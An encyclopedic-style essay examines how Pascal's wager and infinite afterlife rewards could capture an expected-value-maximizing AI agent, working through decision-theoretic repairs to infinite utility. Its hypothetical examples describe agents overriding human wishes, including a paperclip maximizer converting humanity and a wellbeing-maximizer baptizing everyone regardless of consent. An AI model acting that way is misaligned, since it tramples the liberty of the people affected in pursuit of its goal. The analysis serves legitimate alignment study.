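# Pascal's wager and infinite afterlife stakes in expected-value-maximizing AI agents

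## Pascal's wager and how it could take over an AI agent's choices

Pascal's wager is an argument for living as a religious believer even if one doubts that God exists. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote it in the mid-seventeenth century, in notes published after his death as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). Earlier philosophers had tried to prove God's existence, but Pascal thought reason could not settle the question. He argued that an undecided person should still bet on God, because the bet risks a finite earthly life and might win an endless happy one, which makes it worth taking even if the chance of winning is small.

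Pascal's argument matters for artificial intelligence because researchers often describe an AI agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, as making the calculation Pascal recommended. The agent estimates the value of each possible outcome of an action, weights each value by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Most people who meet Pascal's argument feel that something is wrong with it and ignore it, but an agent that chose only by this calculation could not. If the calculation favored Pascal's conclusion, the agent would act on a religious hypothesis (a claim that some act brings reward or punishment from a supernatural power, usually after death and without end) even while it considered that hypothesis almost certainly false. This would be a case of capture, in which one hypothesis determines all of an agent's choices, whatever the finite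 losses.

### Expected utility

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, introduce the sum with a small bet. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads you collect $10, and if it lands tails you pay $1. Assume that you care only about the money and that each dollar is worth as much to you as the last. For each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

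- Take the bet: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5
- Decline it: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0

The total is the option's expected utility, where "utility" means the value of an outcome. Under standard decision theory, a rational chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility, so you should take the bet. An agent that always chooses this way, using its own model of the world and its own goal, is an expected-value maximizer.

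The $4.50 is an average, and no single coin flip pays that amount. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, Jackson uses this to explain the rule, since someone who took a favorable bet repeatedly would make money in the long run.

An expected-value maximizer will accept longer odds for a bigger prize, because a larger payoff can make up for a lower probability. Suppose the coin is bent so that heads comes up less often. With $10 to win on heads and $1 to lose on tails, the bet is worth taking until the chance of heads falls to 1 in 11, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. If the prize rises to $1,000, the break-even chance drops to 1 in 1,001.

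### Pascal's argument in three premises

In *Pensées*, Pascal compares betting on God to a game with even odds and a stake of one life. You might play if the prize were two lives, and you would be imprudent to refuse if it were three. The prize for betting on God is an eternity of happy life. Pascal tells his imagined opponent that the bet "is not optional," because a person who declines to bet on God has in effect bet against him.

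In *Pascal's Wager*, his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek explains that Pascal doesn't need to set the probability of God's existence at one half once the prize is infinite. This helps Pascal's case, because many of his readers would never have granted that figure. Hájek also finds several arguments tangled together in the passage, some of which don't use probabilities. "Pascal's wager" usually refers to the argument based on expected utility.

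Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets it out in three premises:

1. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive probability.
2. The outcomes have the values in the matrix below, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are finite numbers.
3. Rationality requires you to perform the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
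|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

From these Pascal concludes that rationality requires you to wager for God.

The finite numbers cover everything that an ordinary life contains: the pleasures a believer gives up, the hours spent at mass, the satisfaction of having been right. Two rules govern the infinity sign. Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive number. The sums are then short:

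- Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞
- Wager against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃) = some finite number

The top line comes to ∞ whether *p* is one half or one in a billion. Pascal's bet therefore has no break-even point at any probability above zero, unlike the dollar bet, which broke even at 1 in 11. Hájek and Jackson call this swamping, meaning that an infinite term in the sum makes every finite term irrelevant. Swamping is why the argument applies so widely, since a reader who gives God one chance in a million gets the same answer as a reader who is nearly convinced.

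Readers disagree about what belongs in the lower left cell. Jackson's simplest version of the wager puts negative infinity there, for hell. Hájek and Jackson think this fits Pascal badly, because he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The dispute doesn't change which row is better, since ∞ is greater than both negative infinity and any finite number.

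All three premises have critics, and Hájek argues that the conclusion does not follow even if they are true, because other courses of action also have infinite expected utility. The long-run defense of expected utility, which would support the third premise, does not obviously apply to Pascal's case, because a person has only one life to stake and cannot repeat the wager to collect the average. Hájek lists this among the standing complaints, since expectation may be a poor guide when the possible results are spread very widely and the choice comes only once. A person who takes that complaint seriously can choose by some other rule, but a machine built to maximize expected value has the third premise built in.

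### Believing, and acting as if one believed

Pascal's imagined listener accepts the arithmetic but cannot make himself believe. Pascal advises him to behave like a believer, as earlier converts did, by taking holy water and having masses said. Belief, he says, will then come by itself.

Jackson distinguishes two kinds of wager. In the doxastic wager (from the Greek for belief), a person comes to believe that God exists. In the acceptance wager, a person acts as if God exists by going to church, praying, reading scripture or joining a religious community. There are two old objections to the doxastic wager. The first is that we can't control what we believe. In an example Jackson takes from the philosopher William Alston, a man offered a fortune to believe that the United States is still a British colony will fail, however much he wants the money. The second is that forming a belief for a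 payoff is irrational, even if one can do it. Neither objection applies to the acceptance wager, because people can choose to go to church, and acting for a payoff is rational under standard theories of rational action.

Jackson still defends the doxastic version. She thinks that when the evidence is ambiguous enough for a rational person to believe or not, a practical reason may rationally decide the matter. Jackson (2023) also argues in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager* that a wagerer whose confidence is too low for faith can still hope that God exists.

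Acting as if one believed is also demanding. Hájek reads Pascal as asking for a way of life that lasts until death, so brief or occasional devotion would not be enough.

The distinction between believing a religion and accepting it as a basis for action matters more for a machine than for us. Suppose an agent stores a 0.05% probability that a religion is true and picks actions by expected utility. It can keep that evidence-based estimate unchanged and still take the acceptance wager. The objections most people think of first, that nobody can believe on command and that nobody should, therefore give no protection, because the agent never needs to believe. *Could Robots Become Religious?*, by the theologian Marius Dorobantu, takes up the separate question of what would make a robot's religiosity authentic. An agent captured by the wager could spend all its resources on missionary work even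 if it failed every test of authentic religion.

One exception is that some hypotheses might reward only the agent's own sincere belief. A maximizer able to rewrite its own model would then have a reason to raise the probability it assigns to such a hypothesis. It would again face a wager about what to believe, but without the psychological obstacle that stopped Pascal's listener, who could not make himself believe at will.

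### An agent in three parts

*Could an AI be Religious?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how an AI would behave if it concluded there was a 5% chance that God exists. When asked in the comments why religion should matter to a machine, the writer described an agent made of three parts.

The first part is a model that predicts what the world will look like after each action the agent could take. The second is a goal, or utility function, that gives each predicted world a score. The third is a rule that picks the action with the highest score. When predictions are uncertain, the rule uses the expected score, calculated as in the coin bet. In that bet, the model gives heads and tails equal probability, the utility function scores outcomes in dollars, and the rule takes the bet because 4.5 is greater than 0.

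This picture is schematic, and how closely any existing system resembles it is an open question. It helps show where an agent can go wrong. A designer can write each of the three parts sensibly, test each on ordinary problems, and still have an agent that behaves bizarrely when the parts work together.

The post's main example is a paperclip maximizer, a stock figure in AI safety: an AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the universe. The physical universe can hold only so many paperclips. Call that ceiling *N*. The agent's model gives Catholicism a 0.05% chance of being true, and predicts that if Catholicism is true and the agent converts the whole of humanity to it, the agent's reward will be infinitely many paperclips. Written out in full, the choice looks like this:

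| | Catholicism true (0.05%) | Catholicism false (99.95%) | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert humanity | ∞ | a finite number below *N* | ∞ |
| Build paperclip factories | at most *N* | at most *N* | at most *N* |

Following the rule, the agent compares the values in the last column and chooses conversion. It runs the missionary campaign even though it is 99.95% confident that doing so will leave it with fewer paperclips.

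This result depends on the reward being infinite. Suppose the promised reward were instead a finite number of paperclips, *R*, and the campaign left the agent with no paperclips if Catholicism was false. Conversion would then have the higher expected value only if 0.0005 × *R* exceeded *N*, so the reward would have to be more than 2,000 times what the agent could otherwise make. If the agent halved its probability for Catholicism, the reward would have to be more than 4,000 times as large. With an infinite reward, conversion has the higher expected value at any positive probability.

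### Where the infinity comes from

One commenter objected that none of this is specific to religion, since you can tell an algorithm to assign infinite utility to anything if it can represent an infinite value. The writer replied that nobody gave the algorithm such an instruction in the paperclip case. Its goal assigns one point to each paperclip, and the infinite value comes from the model's prediction of how many paperclips there would be, with each counted the same as any other.

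A reviewer could miss this problem even after reading the goal line by line, because the goal contains no infinite value, no mention of God and no reason to expect evangelism. The writer concludes that the resulting behavior would be very hard to predict, and suggests in passing that regularization (training techniques that discourage extreme or overcomplicated solutions) might help.

Designers don't have to write infinity into a goal for infinite values to arise, but they do have to leave the goal without an upper limit. The paperclip goal has no limit because every additional paperclip adds the same amount to the score, however many there already are. If the designers had capped the score, it would stay finite even if the model predicted infinitely many paperclips.

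Catholicism does not promise paperclips, a weakness in the example that the thread never pursued. The 0.05% is the agent's probability that Catholicism is true, but the calculation needs the probability that Catholicism is true *and* that God would reward the agent with paperclips for converting humanity. That probability must be smaller, perhaps by a very large factor. By Pascal's arithmetic, this changes nothing as long as the probability is above zero. The result is odd, because the agent's behavior then depends on a detail that no believer has ever believed.

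### What the commenters said against it

Some of the other objections in the thread don't apply to the paperclip maximizer. One commenter pointed out that nobody knows how to program an AI to value morality. This is a fair reply to the post's separate claim that an AI built to be moral would give weight to religious revelation because so little else connects facts about the world to duties. But a paperclip maximizer isn't programmed to be moral, so the objection doesn't affect that case. The same commenter warned that an AI guided by scripture might approve of killing infants or of endless torture in hell. The post's writer thought a religious AI would be relatively friendly but gave no real argument for this.

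A sharper objection was that a careful reasoner should give religions no chance of being true, because they make claims that contradict each other or that evidence has since refuted. The writer replied that there can be evidence against a religion without a disproof of it. This is a weak defense of religion, but it is enough to defend the example, which only requires a probability above zero.

The best objection was that religious claims are not special among claims about infinite outcomes. Many other beliefs also predict infinities, and a religion as detailed as Catholicism should be less probable than a simpler hypothesis with the same payoff. The writer answered that simplicity cannot decide the matter, because "these actions bring an infinite reward" is no more complicated than "every other action brings it". An agent therefore needs some evidence to lean one way, and the existence of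 religions is weak and imperfect evidence. Whether the agent should still lean that way after considering competing religions is a separate, hard question.

If the commenter is right, the worry is if anything larger, because the mechanism has more ways to start. But *Life after death for Pascal's Wager?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a reason to expect supernatural hypotheses to have higher expected utility than the other candidates. Future beings who simulate the past and reward the simulated people who behaved well would presumably have finite resources, so they could give only finite rewards. Any supernatural creator able to give an infinite reward would therefore offer more expected utility.

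### Whose afterlife is at stake

Pascal's gambler gives up his own pleasures for a chance to go to heaven himself. Hájek reads Pascal as treating salvation as the best thing possible *for the person wagering*. When the gambler is a machine, three different things can replace salvation as the prize, and some make a stronger case than others.

In the version of the wager closest to Pascal's, the agent seeks reward for itself. This version would suit an AI whose goal is to maximize the total of some reward signal over an unlimited future. The agent's model would have to allow some chance that the agent, or something that counts as the agent, keeps receiving reward after its hardware is gone. Traditional doctrines of heaven are about people and contain little about software, so the model would have to extend them a long way.

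The case changes when the reward is salvation for the humans the AI serves. *Could an AI be Religious?* also gives an example of this, in which an AI instructed to maximize human wellbeing might try to baptize every human to guarantee their salvation. The paper considers this very likely for an agent that maximizes expectations. It requires no strange extension of doctrine, since the religion already promises humans eternal happiness. The outcome depends on whether "human wellbeing" in the agent's goal includes wellbeing after death. A designer might never have thought about this, and if the goal adds up human wellbeing wherever the model predicts it, heaven is included by default.

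Pascal asks readers to stake their own lives, whereas the baptizing machine stakes other people's. One commenter on the post observed that religion can make suffering easier to justify, other people's as much as one's own, because suffering matters less beside eternal salvation. In the matrix, the comfort, liberty and earthly lives of everyone who would rather not be baptized are all part of the finite entry *f*₁, which makes no difference to the total.

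Theology itself might weaken the wager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a suggestion by the philosopher William James that God may decline to reward people who take up faith for such mercenary reasons, and a baptism imposed by a machine might count for even less. An agent that took this seriously would presumably switch from forced baptism to persuasion, which is gentler, but the wager would still control its choices. The philosopher J. L. Mackie raises a more basic problem. If God has chosen in advance whom to save, whatever they do, then nothing the agent does can affect who is saved, and the wager gives it no reason to act. A religious hypothesis can influence a maximizer only if it ties the reward to something the maximizer can do.

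The third stand-in is whatever the agent's goal counts, such as paperclips, proofs of theorems, or dollars in an account. A supernatural power that can do anything can make any of these. This is the most general form of the worry, since it applies even to agents with no interest in souls. It is also the least probable, as noted above, because the agent has to suppose that God would reward it with the particular thing its goal counts. The baptism case seems the one to take most seriously, because it requires the fewest assumptions and because an agent is far more likely to be told to "help people" than to "make paperclips".

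### Four conditions for capture

Capture by an infinite afterlife reward needs four conditions to hold together, and the paperclip example meets all of them by assumption.

For the wager to take over, the agent's goal must have no upper limit. Suppose the paperclip goal is scored from 0 to 100, and building factories is sure to score 60. A missionary campaign would score 100 if Catholicism were true and 59 if it were false. The campaign's expected score is then (0.0005 × 100) + (0.9995 × 59), or about 59.02, so the agent builds factories. As Hájek and Jackson point out, a large enough finite reward can have the same effect as an infinite one, so the condition doesn't require infinite value. Any real audience for the wager is finite, so some member gives God the smallest positive probability, and a finite prize big enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone else. Such a prize always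 exists if the scale has no upper limit.

The wager also requires the agent to give the religious hypothesis a positive probability. By the usual convention zero times infinity is zero, so the infinite prize adds nothing to the expected value for a strict atheist who gives the hypothesis probability zero. Many philosophers think that no rational person may do this. They accept regularity, the principle that only impossible claims may get probability zero, and so consider an agent dogmatic if it rules out every god in advance. Others deny that the hypothesis must have a probability at all. Hájek and Jackson discuss the possibility that a question so far beyond our evidence has no probability for us, in which case the expected value can't be calculated. For an AI agent, whether the hypothesis gets a positive probability depends on how its designers set its starting probabilities, and some formal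 models of ideal agents give a positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express.

The wager also requires that no rival hypothesis cancel the first. If the agent's model also contains a god who grants infinite paperclips to whoever *prevents* humanity's conversion to Catholicism, both courses of action have infinite expected utility, and the sum no longer favors either. If the rival god also punishes conversion with an infinite loss, the expected utility of converting humanity becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The agent's decision rule then no longer favors conversion, but only because it can't rank the options.

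Lastly, the agent's decision rule must count every probability, however small. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith has defended a principle of "rationally negligible probabilities", which lets a chooser disregard outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the paperclip maximizer would go back to its factories, because the 0.05% chance it gives the religion is only one in two thousand. But this works only if the agent finds the religion improbable enough. Hájek and Jackson note that rounding down to zero doesn't help someone who thinks God's existence is unlikely but not far-fetched. The post began with an AI that put the probability of God's existence at 5%, and the same threshold would leave the infinite reward in that AI's calculation.

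## What an infinite reward does to expected-value arithmetic

Pascal's wager can persuade an agent only if the agent can include ∞ in its expected-value sum and still rank its options. Standard expected utility theory excludes infinite values, and for good reason, since plain ∞ makes almost every option equally good. An agent using plain ∞ would not accept the wager on these grounds. But philosophers have proposed several repairs to the arithmetic, and an agent that used one of them would accept it.

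### The continuity axiom

Decision theorists use axioms, which are conditions on a chooser's preferences between gambles, to derive the claim that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility. If the preferences meet the axioms, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Hájek and Jackson point out that the classical versions of the theory all include some form of an axiom called continuity.

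Suppose you like C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A. Continuity requires some probability *r* at which you are indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives you C with probability *r* and A otherwise. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls *r*. If A is nothing, B is $1 and C is $10, and you care only about the money, you are indifferent when the dial is set to 0.1.

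Now let C be salvation, worth ∞. If *r* is above zero, the gamble is worth (*r* × ∞) + ((1 − *r*) × 0) = ∞, so you prefer it to the dollar. If *r* is zero, the gamble is worth nothing, so you prefer the dollar. No value of *r* makes you indifferent between the two, so continuity fails.

The continuity axiom rules out any single outcome being infinitely better than another, but it doesn't put an upper limit on value. A goal that scores one point per paperclip can satisfy the axiom as long as every possible outcome contains a finite number of paperclips. Even then, a gamble with infinitely many possible finite prizes can have an infinite expected value, which causes similar trouble.

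Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, shows that two more axioms fail along with continuity. One requires that improving a prize without changing the odds improve the gamble, but a coin toss that pays ∞ on heads and 1 on tails has the same expected utility as one that pays ∞ on heads and nothing on tails. The other requires that a bigger chance of the better prize be preferable, but every nonzero chance of ∞ has the same expected utility. The philosopher Edward McClennen objected on these grounds that Pascal needs the rule of maximizing expected utility, while the usual justification for that rule assumes preferences that his infinite reward makes impossible.

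This gives a human reader a reason to distrust the argument. It helps less with a machine that has the expected-value rule built in, because the machine can apply the rule without a theorem to justify it.

### Why almost every action ties

The expected values in Pascal's matrix depend on two rules for ∞. Hájek and Jackson call them reflexivity under multiplication (*r* × ∞ = ∞ for any probability *r* above zero) and reflexivity under addition (∞ + *x* = ∞ for any finite number *x*). Reflexivity under addition fits Pascal's view that salvation is the best thing possible and that nothing could improve it.

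The multiplication property gives the wager its reach, but in 1986 the philosopher Antony Duff noticed that it also undoes the argument, and Hájek later developed the point. Suppose you let a lottery with a million tickets decide for you. If ticket number 1 wins, you wager for God, and otherwise you wager against him. Write *f* for the finite expected utility of wagering against God. The lottery plan is then worth:

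(1/1,000,000 × ∞) + (999,999/1,000,000 × *f*) = ∞

A plan that leaves the choice to chance in this way is a mixed strategy. This one will almost certainly lead you to wager against God, but it has the same expected utility as a lifetime of devotion.

Hájek argues that even after your lottery ticket has lost, your expectation is still infinite whatever you do next, because you might yet come to wager for God by some other route. This answers a possible objection that the lottery only postpones the problem, since a loser faces Pascal's choice again and should wager for God. The same reasoning applies to actions that have nothing to do with religion. If you go out for a beer, there is some chance that you will end up a believer, and the principle of regularity forbids you to put that chance at zero. The same is true of practicing devil worship, and of tying your shoe, an example Jackson and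 Rogers give in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*. Only an act certain never to lead to a wager for God would have finite expected utility, and an agent that obeys regularity has no such act available.

The paperclip maximizer that gives Catholicism a 0.05% chance is in the same position. Its missionary campaign has infinite expected value. So do building factories and tearing them down, because after either one the agent might still come to convert humanity. Nearly all of its actions tie for the highest expected value, so its next action depends on its programmed tie-breaking rule, perhaps taking the first action on a list or choosing at random. The wager hasn't captured the agent, but the agent has little protection, since expected value no longer distinguishes a good ordinary decision from a ruinous one.

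### Infinite reward and infinite punishment in one sum

Adding an infinite loss, such as hell, can make expected utility undefined. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) compare two biased coins. The first brings an infinite reward nine times in ten and an infinite loss otherwise, and the second has the odds reversed. Anybody would rather toss the first coin. But the expected utilities are (0.9 × ∞) + (0.1 × −∞) and (0.1 × ∞) + (0.9 × −∞), and both reduce to ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Defining ∞ − ∞ as zero would not work, because ∞ + 1 = ∞, and subtracting ∞ from both sides would then give 1 = 0.

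Floating-point arithmetic, which most computers use for numbers with decimals, returns "not a number" for ∞ − ∞. Testing whether this result is greater than, less than or equal to another number always gives false. A program searching for its highest-scoring option may therefore keep a meaningless score or skip it, depending on the order of its comparisons. Zero times ∞ also gives "not a number", although philosophers by convention set that product to zero. An agent that assigns zero probability to a religion promising an infinite reward can therefore still get "not a number" as its expected value, unless its programmer made it exclude outcomes with zero probability.

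### Choosing the best chance of the prize

Jackson and Rogers think results like these reveal a technical fault in the mathematics but don't undermine the substance of Pascal's reasoning. They imagine a choice between two gambles, each offering a chance at a heaven with the same happiness at every moment. One gives you a 0.000001 chance of entering heaven and the other a 0.999999 chance, and in both cases the alternative is annihilation. It seems obvious that you should take the better odds, so a theory that values the two gambles equally needs changing.

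The simplest change is the philosopher George Schlesinger's proposal that, when expected utilities are infinite, an agent should choose the act with the highest probability of winning the prize. If God exists with probability *p* and an act leads you to wager for him with probability *q*, the act gives you a *q* × *p* chance of salvation. Wagering outright is therefore better than the million-ticket lottery under this rule, because it makes *q* equal to 1 and gives you a chance of *p*, while the lottery gives you *p*/1,000,000.

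Bartha agrees with that verdict but finds the rule ad hoc unless it follows from a general account of preferences. Hájek and Jackson ask what the options are once we consider probabilities of wagering. The act that maximizes your chance of the infinite reward may be trying or intending to wager, and Pascal's matrix included neither.

The rule also covers few cases, since it only compares chances of the same prize or of equally good prizes. Take a coin toss between heaven and a finite gain of 10,000, and another between heaven and a finite loss of 10,000. Both give a one-half chance of heaven and have an expected utility of ∞, so Schlesinger's rule leaves them tied. Still, a programmer could add the rule to an agent in a line or two of code, and the agent would then rank the missionary campaign first again.

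### Measuring outcomes against each other

Bartha's own repair never gives salvation a value. He measures outcomes against one another, as ratios. Write U(A, B; Z) for the utility of A relative to B, where Z is a base-point: an outcome no better than A or B that serves as the zero mark. For ordinary goods with utilities *u*, this is

U(A, B; Z) = (*u*(A) − *u*(Z)) / (*u*(B) − *u*(Z))

If Z is worth 0, A is worth 5 and B is worth 10, then the utility of A relative to B, measured from Z, is 0.5. Infinite relative utility can be defined by choices, without using an infinite quantity. A is infinitely valuable relative to B if you would give up B for any chance of A, however small, even though you get Z if you lose.

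The agent then maximizes expected utility relative to the best outcome, which in Pascal's case is salvation. On this scale, salvation scores 1 and every finite outcome scores 0.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Wager for God with probability *q* | *q* | 0 | *qp* |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

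This is Schlesinger's ordering, now supported by Bartha's proof that relative utilities exist and follow the expected-value formula for any preferences that meet the usual axioms apart from continuity. The method can also handle hell, with damnation as the base-point. A gamble with a 0.9 chance of heaven and a 0.1 chance of hell then scores 0.9, and one with the chances reversed scores 0.1. The ordinary expected values of both gambles are undefined.

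Continuity is still lost, though, and there are other problems. Because the table scores every finite outcome at 0, a happy life without salvation gets the same score as a wretched one. To tell them apart, the agent needs another table measured against a finite outcome. Another problem arises if infinite rewards come in grades, such as an ordinary heaven and a deluxe one whose every moment is infinitely happy. Bartha would not give up a guaranteed place in the ordinary heaven for a small chance of the deluxe one if losing meant a mortal life. He offers an optional rule, the Parallax Postulate, under which any two infinite goods count as relatively equal when the fallback is an earthly life, much as two very distant stars show no shift against each other as the Earth moves. Someone who rejects the postulate can take the gamble without breaking any of the axioms Bartha keeps, so a designer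 would have to decide whether the agent should follow it.

On Bartha's account, valuing salvation infinitely is the same as being willing to trade any finite good for any chance of it. He also concedes that Pascal's argument therefore gives somebody who lacks that preference no reason to wager. A person may well lack it, but the paperclip maximizer has it because of its goal. It already prefers a probability *r* of *N* paperclips to *M* certain ones whenever *N* is greater than *M*/*r*, and an infinite supply is greater than every such *N*.

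### Infinite numbers that behave like finite ones

Another approach still assigns salvation a number, but replaces ∞ with an infinite number that obeys ordinary arithmetic. In the 1970s the mathematician John Conway constructed a system that includes such numbers, the surreals. He defined each number by two sets of earlier ones, a left set of smaller numbers and a right set of larger ones. The number with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in its left set, and nothing in its right set, is ω (omega). It is larger than every real number. Unlike with ∞, half of ω is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0.

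With salvation at ω, wagering for God is worth *p*ω + (1 − *p*)*f*₁, where *f*₁ is the finite value of a believer's life if there is no God. A mixed strategy that leads to a wager with probability *q* is worth

*q*(*p*ω + (1 − *p*)*f*₁) + (1 − *q*)*f*

which rises as *q* rises, so the lottery no longer ties with devotion. Chen and Rubio test the system on six coin tosses:

| Coin toss | Expected utility with ∞ | Expected utility with ω |
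|---|---|---|
| Infinite reward or 10,000, even odds | ∞ | 0.5ω + 5,000 |
| Infinite reward or nothing, even odds | ∞ | 0.5ω |
| Infinite reward or −10,000, even odds | ∞ | 0.5ω − 5,000 |
| Infinite reward (90%) or infinite loss (10%) | undefined | 0.8ω |
| Infinite reward or infinite loss, even odds | undefined | 0 |
| Infinite reward (10%) or infinite loss (90%) | undefined | −0.8ω |

The right-hand column puts each group of three in the order that most people would choose.

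Bartha had complained that nobody had justified maximizing expected utility when the utilities are surreal. Chen and Rubio prove a theorem that justifies it for finite collections of possibilities. They even recover a form of continuity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every positive real number. If salvation has infinite utility ω and a dollar has utility 1, you are indifferent between a dollar and a 1/ω chance of salvation, since (1/ω) × ω = 1. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gave God's existence an infinitesimal probability could escape the wager.

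A programmer might prefer a simpler method that Hájek describes. Each outcome gets two scores, one for earthly value and one for heavenly value. The agent compares options on heavenly value first and uses earthly value only to break ties. If salvation has a heavenly value of 1 and everything else has 0, then wagering scores *p* on the heavenly side and a mixed strategy scores *qp*, so wagering again ranks higher.

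Hájek thinks all such devices make Pascal give up too much, because they allow for something better than salvation. If salvation is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better, and ω² is as far above ω as ω is above 1. Adding a third score to the pairs also makes room for something better. He concludes that any version of the wager faces a dilemma, since every action ties if salvation's value has both properties of ∞, and salvation is nowhere near the best thing possible if it has neither. Bartha claims to escape the dilemma because he assigns salvation no number that another number could exceed. Jackson and Rogers would drop the claim that nothing could be better than salvation, which they find much less plausible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of salvation is better than a 0.1 chance.

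I find it hard to see why any of this should matter to a machine.

 Hájek's dilemma is about staying faithful to Pascal's theology, and an AI agent only needs numbers that put its options in order.

### Building an infinite value out of finite pieces

With surreal utilities, someone has to stipulate that salvation is worth ω. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) instead gets infinite values by adding up finite ones, which suits the usual picture of heaven as unending happiness. He uses the hyperreals, a different extension of the real numbers, in which an infinite sequence of real numbers can represent an infinite number.

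An afterlife with one unit of happiness every day has running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ord calls the number this sequence represents ω, which plays the same role as Conway's ω but belongs to a different system. Two units a day give running totals of 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is 2ω. If the one-unit afterlife instead starts with a day of no happiness, the totals are 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is ω − 1. With plain ∞, all three afterlives would have the same value.

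If heaven is worth *k*ω and its probability is *p*, Ord values the wager at *pk*ω. He applies this to Hájek's objection, so that a one-in-a-million chance of taking the wager is worth a millionth as much as the wager itself.

Ord acknowledges several problems with the method. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and mathematicians have to stipulate which sets count as large. The stipulation makes no difference for a steady stream of happiness, but it does for an afterlife that alternates between bliss and torment, each stronger than the last, with daily values of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The total is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on the stipulation, so the same afterlife could be infinitely good or infinitely bad. Ord also has no principled reason for measuring with ω rather than some other infinite number. Delay can cause an infinite loss,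 since starting a life with daily values of 1, 2, 3 and so on one day later lowers its total by ω. Finally, the method doesn't settle what value to assign to an infinite good that has no finite parts.

He also says that his theory is fanatical, meaning here that any real chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, beats every finite good. His best guess is that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand, so that a person may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best. Such limits can't help an expected-value maximizer, which by definition always takes the option it ranks highest.

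### A 0.9 chance against a 0.1 chance

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. Path A has a 0.9 chance of salvation and otherwise leads to a modest life worth 50. Path B has a 0.1 chance of salvation and otherwise leads to a life of luxury worth 1,000,000.

| | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ∞ | (0.9 × ∞) + (0.1 × 50) = ∞ | (0.1 × ∞) + (0.9 × 1,000,000) = ∞ | Tie |
| Relative utilities | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9 | (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.1 | A |
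| Hyperreal values, salvation at ω | 0.9ω + 5 | 0.1ω + 900,000 | A |

In the last row, A leads by 0.8ω − 899,995, which is still infinite.

If A's chance of salvation is instead one in a billion, and B is a guaranteed life of luxury with no chance of salvation, relative utilities give A 0.000000001 and B 0. With hyperreal values, A is worth a billionth of ω plus about 50, which is larger than any finite number, and B is worth 1,000,000. A ranks higher under both methods. An agent that uses either method to distinguish a 0.9 chance of heaven from a 0.1 chance will also give up a million units of ordinary good for a one-in-a-billion chance.

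### The wager after the repairs

A designer who found that an agent rated all its actions equally would want to fix it, but each of these fixes makes the agent prefer the missionary campaign again. Suppose the campaign has a 10% chance of converting humanity, while building factories leaves a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent converts humanity later. If Catholicism has a probability of 0.0005 and the reward is ω paperclips, the campaign is worth 5 × 10⁻⁵ω and the factories 5 × 10⁻¹³ω, plus finite amounts. The campaign's infinite term is a hundred million times larger, so no finite number of extra paperclips from the factories could make up the difference.

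With plain ∞, a machine told to maximize human wellbeing gains nothing by baptizing a second person, because ∞ + ∞ = ∞. Under a repair that makes each person's salvation worth ω, every further baptism adds another *p*ω to the total, so the machine has a reason to baptize everyone.

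## How a religious hypothesis gets its probability in an AI agent

An agent that can rank infinite rewards will pursue one at any positive probability, so a designer who wants to stop it might look next at the probability. The 0.05% chance that the paperclip maximizer gave Catholicism was simply picked for the example. A working agent needs a procedure for assigning probabilities, and one that gave every religious hypothesis zero probability would stop the wager.

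### Setting the probability to zero

Regularity, the principle that only impossible claims get a probability of zero, forbids assigning zero to any religion that could be true. Hájek and Jackson give the usual reason for accepting the principle, which is that our evidence against God doesn't seem decisive enough for complete certainty. Philosophers of religion commonly think that God either exists necessarily or could not exist at all, and regularity permits an atheist to assign zero if God is impossible. But Hájek and Jackson compare the case with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is also either necessarily true or necessarily false, but a person without a proof shouldn't be certain which.

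An agent that learns has another reason not to give a hypothesis zero probability. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the hypothesis's old probability by the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An agent that gave Catholicism a starting probability of zero would therefore keep it at zero even after seeing every prophecy in scripture come true. If the agent started at one in a billion, it would reach even odds after about thirty independent observations, each twice as likely if the religion is true as if it is false.

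The case against regularity is that nobody can obey it everywhere. In Hájek and Jackson's example, a radium atom might decay at exactly noon, but the probability that it decays at that exact instant is zero, as it is for every other instant. No assignment of real numbers can give every instant a positive probability. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. All the possibilities with positive probability can therefore be numbered 1, 2, 3 and onward, but a continuum has too many instants to number this way. So someone can give God's existence probability zero without calling it impossible, though Hájek and Jackson add that this may still be dogmatic. The argument shows that some possibilities must get probability zero, but it gives no reason to choose the religious ones.

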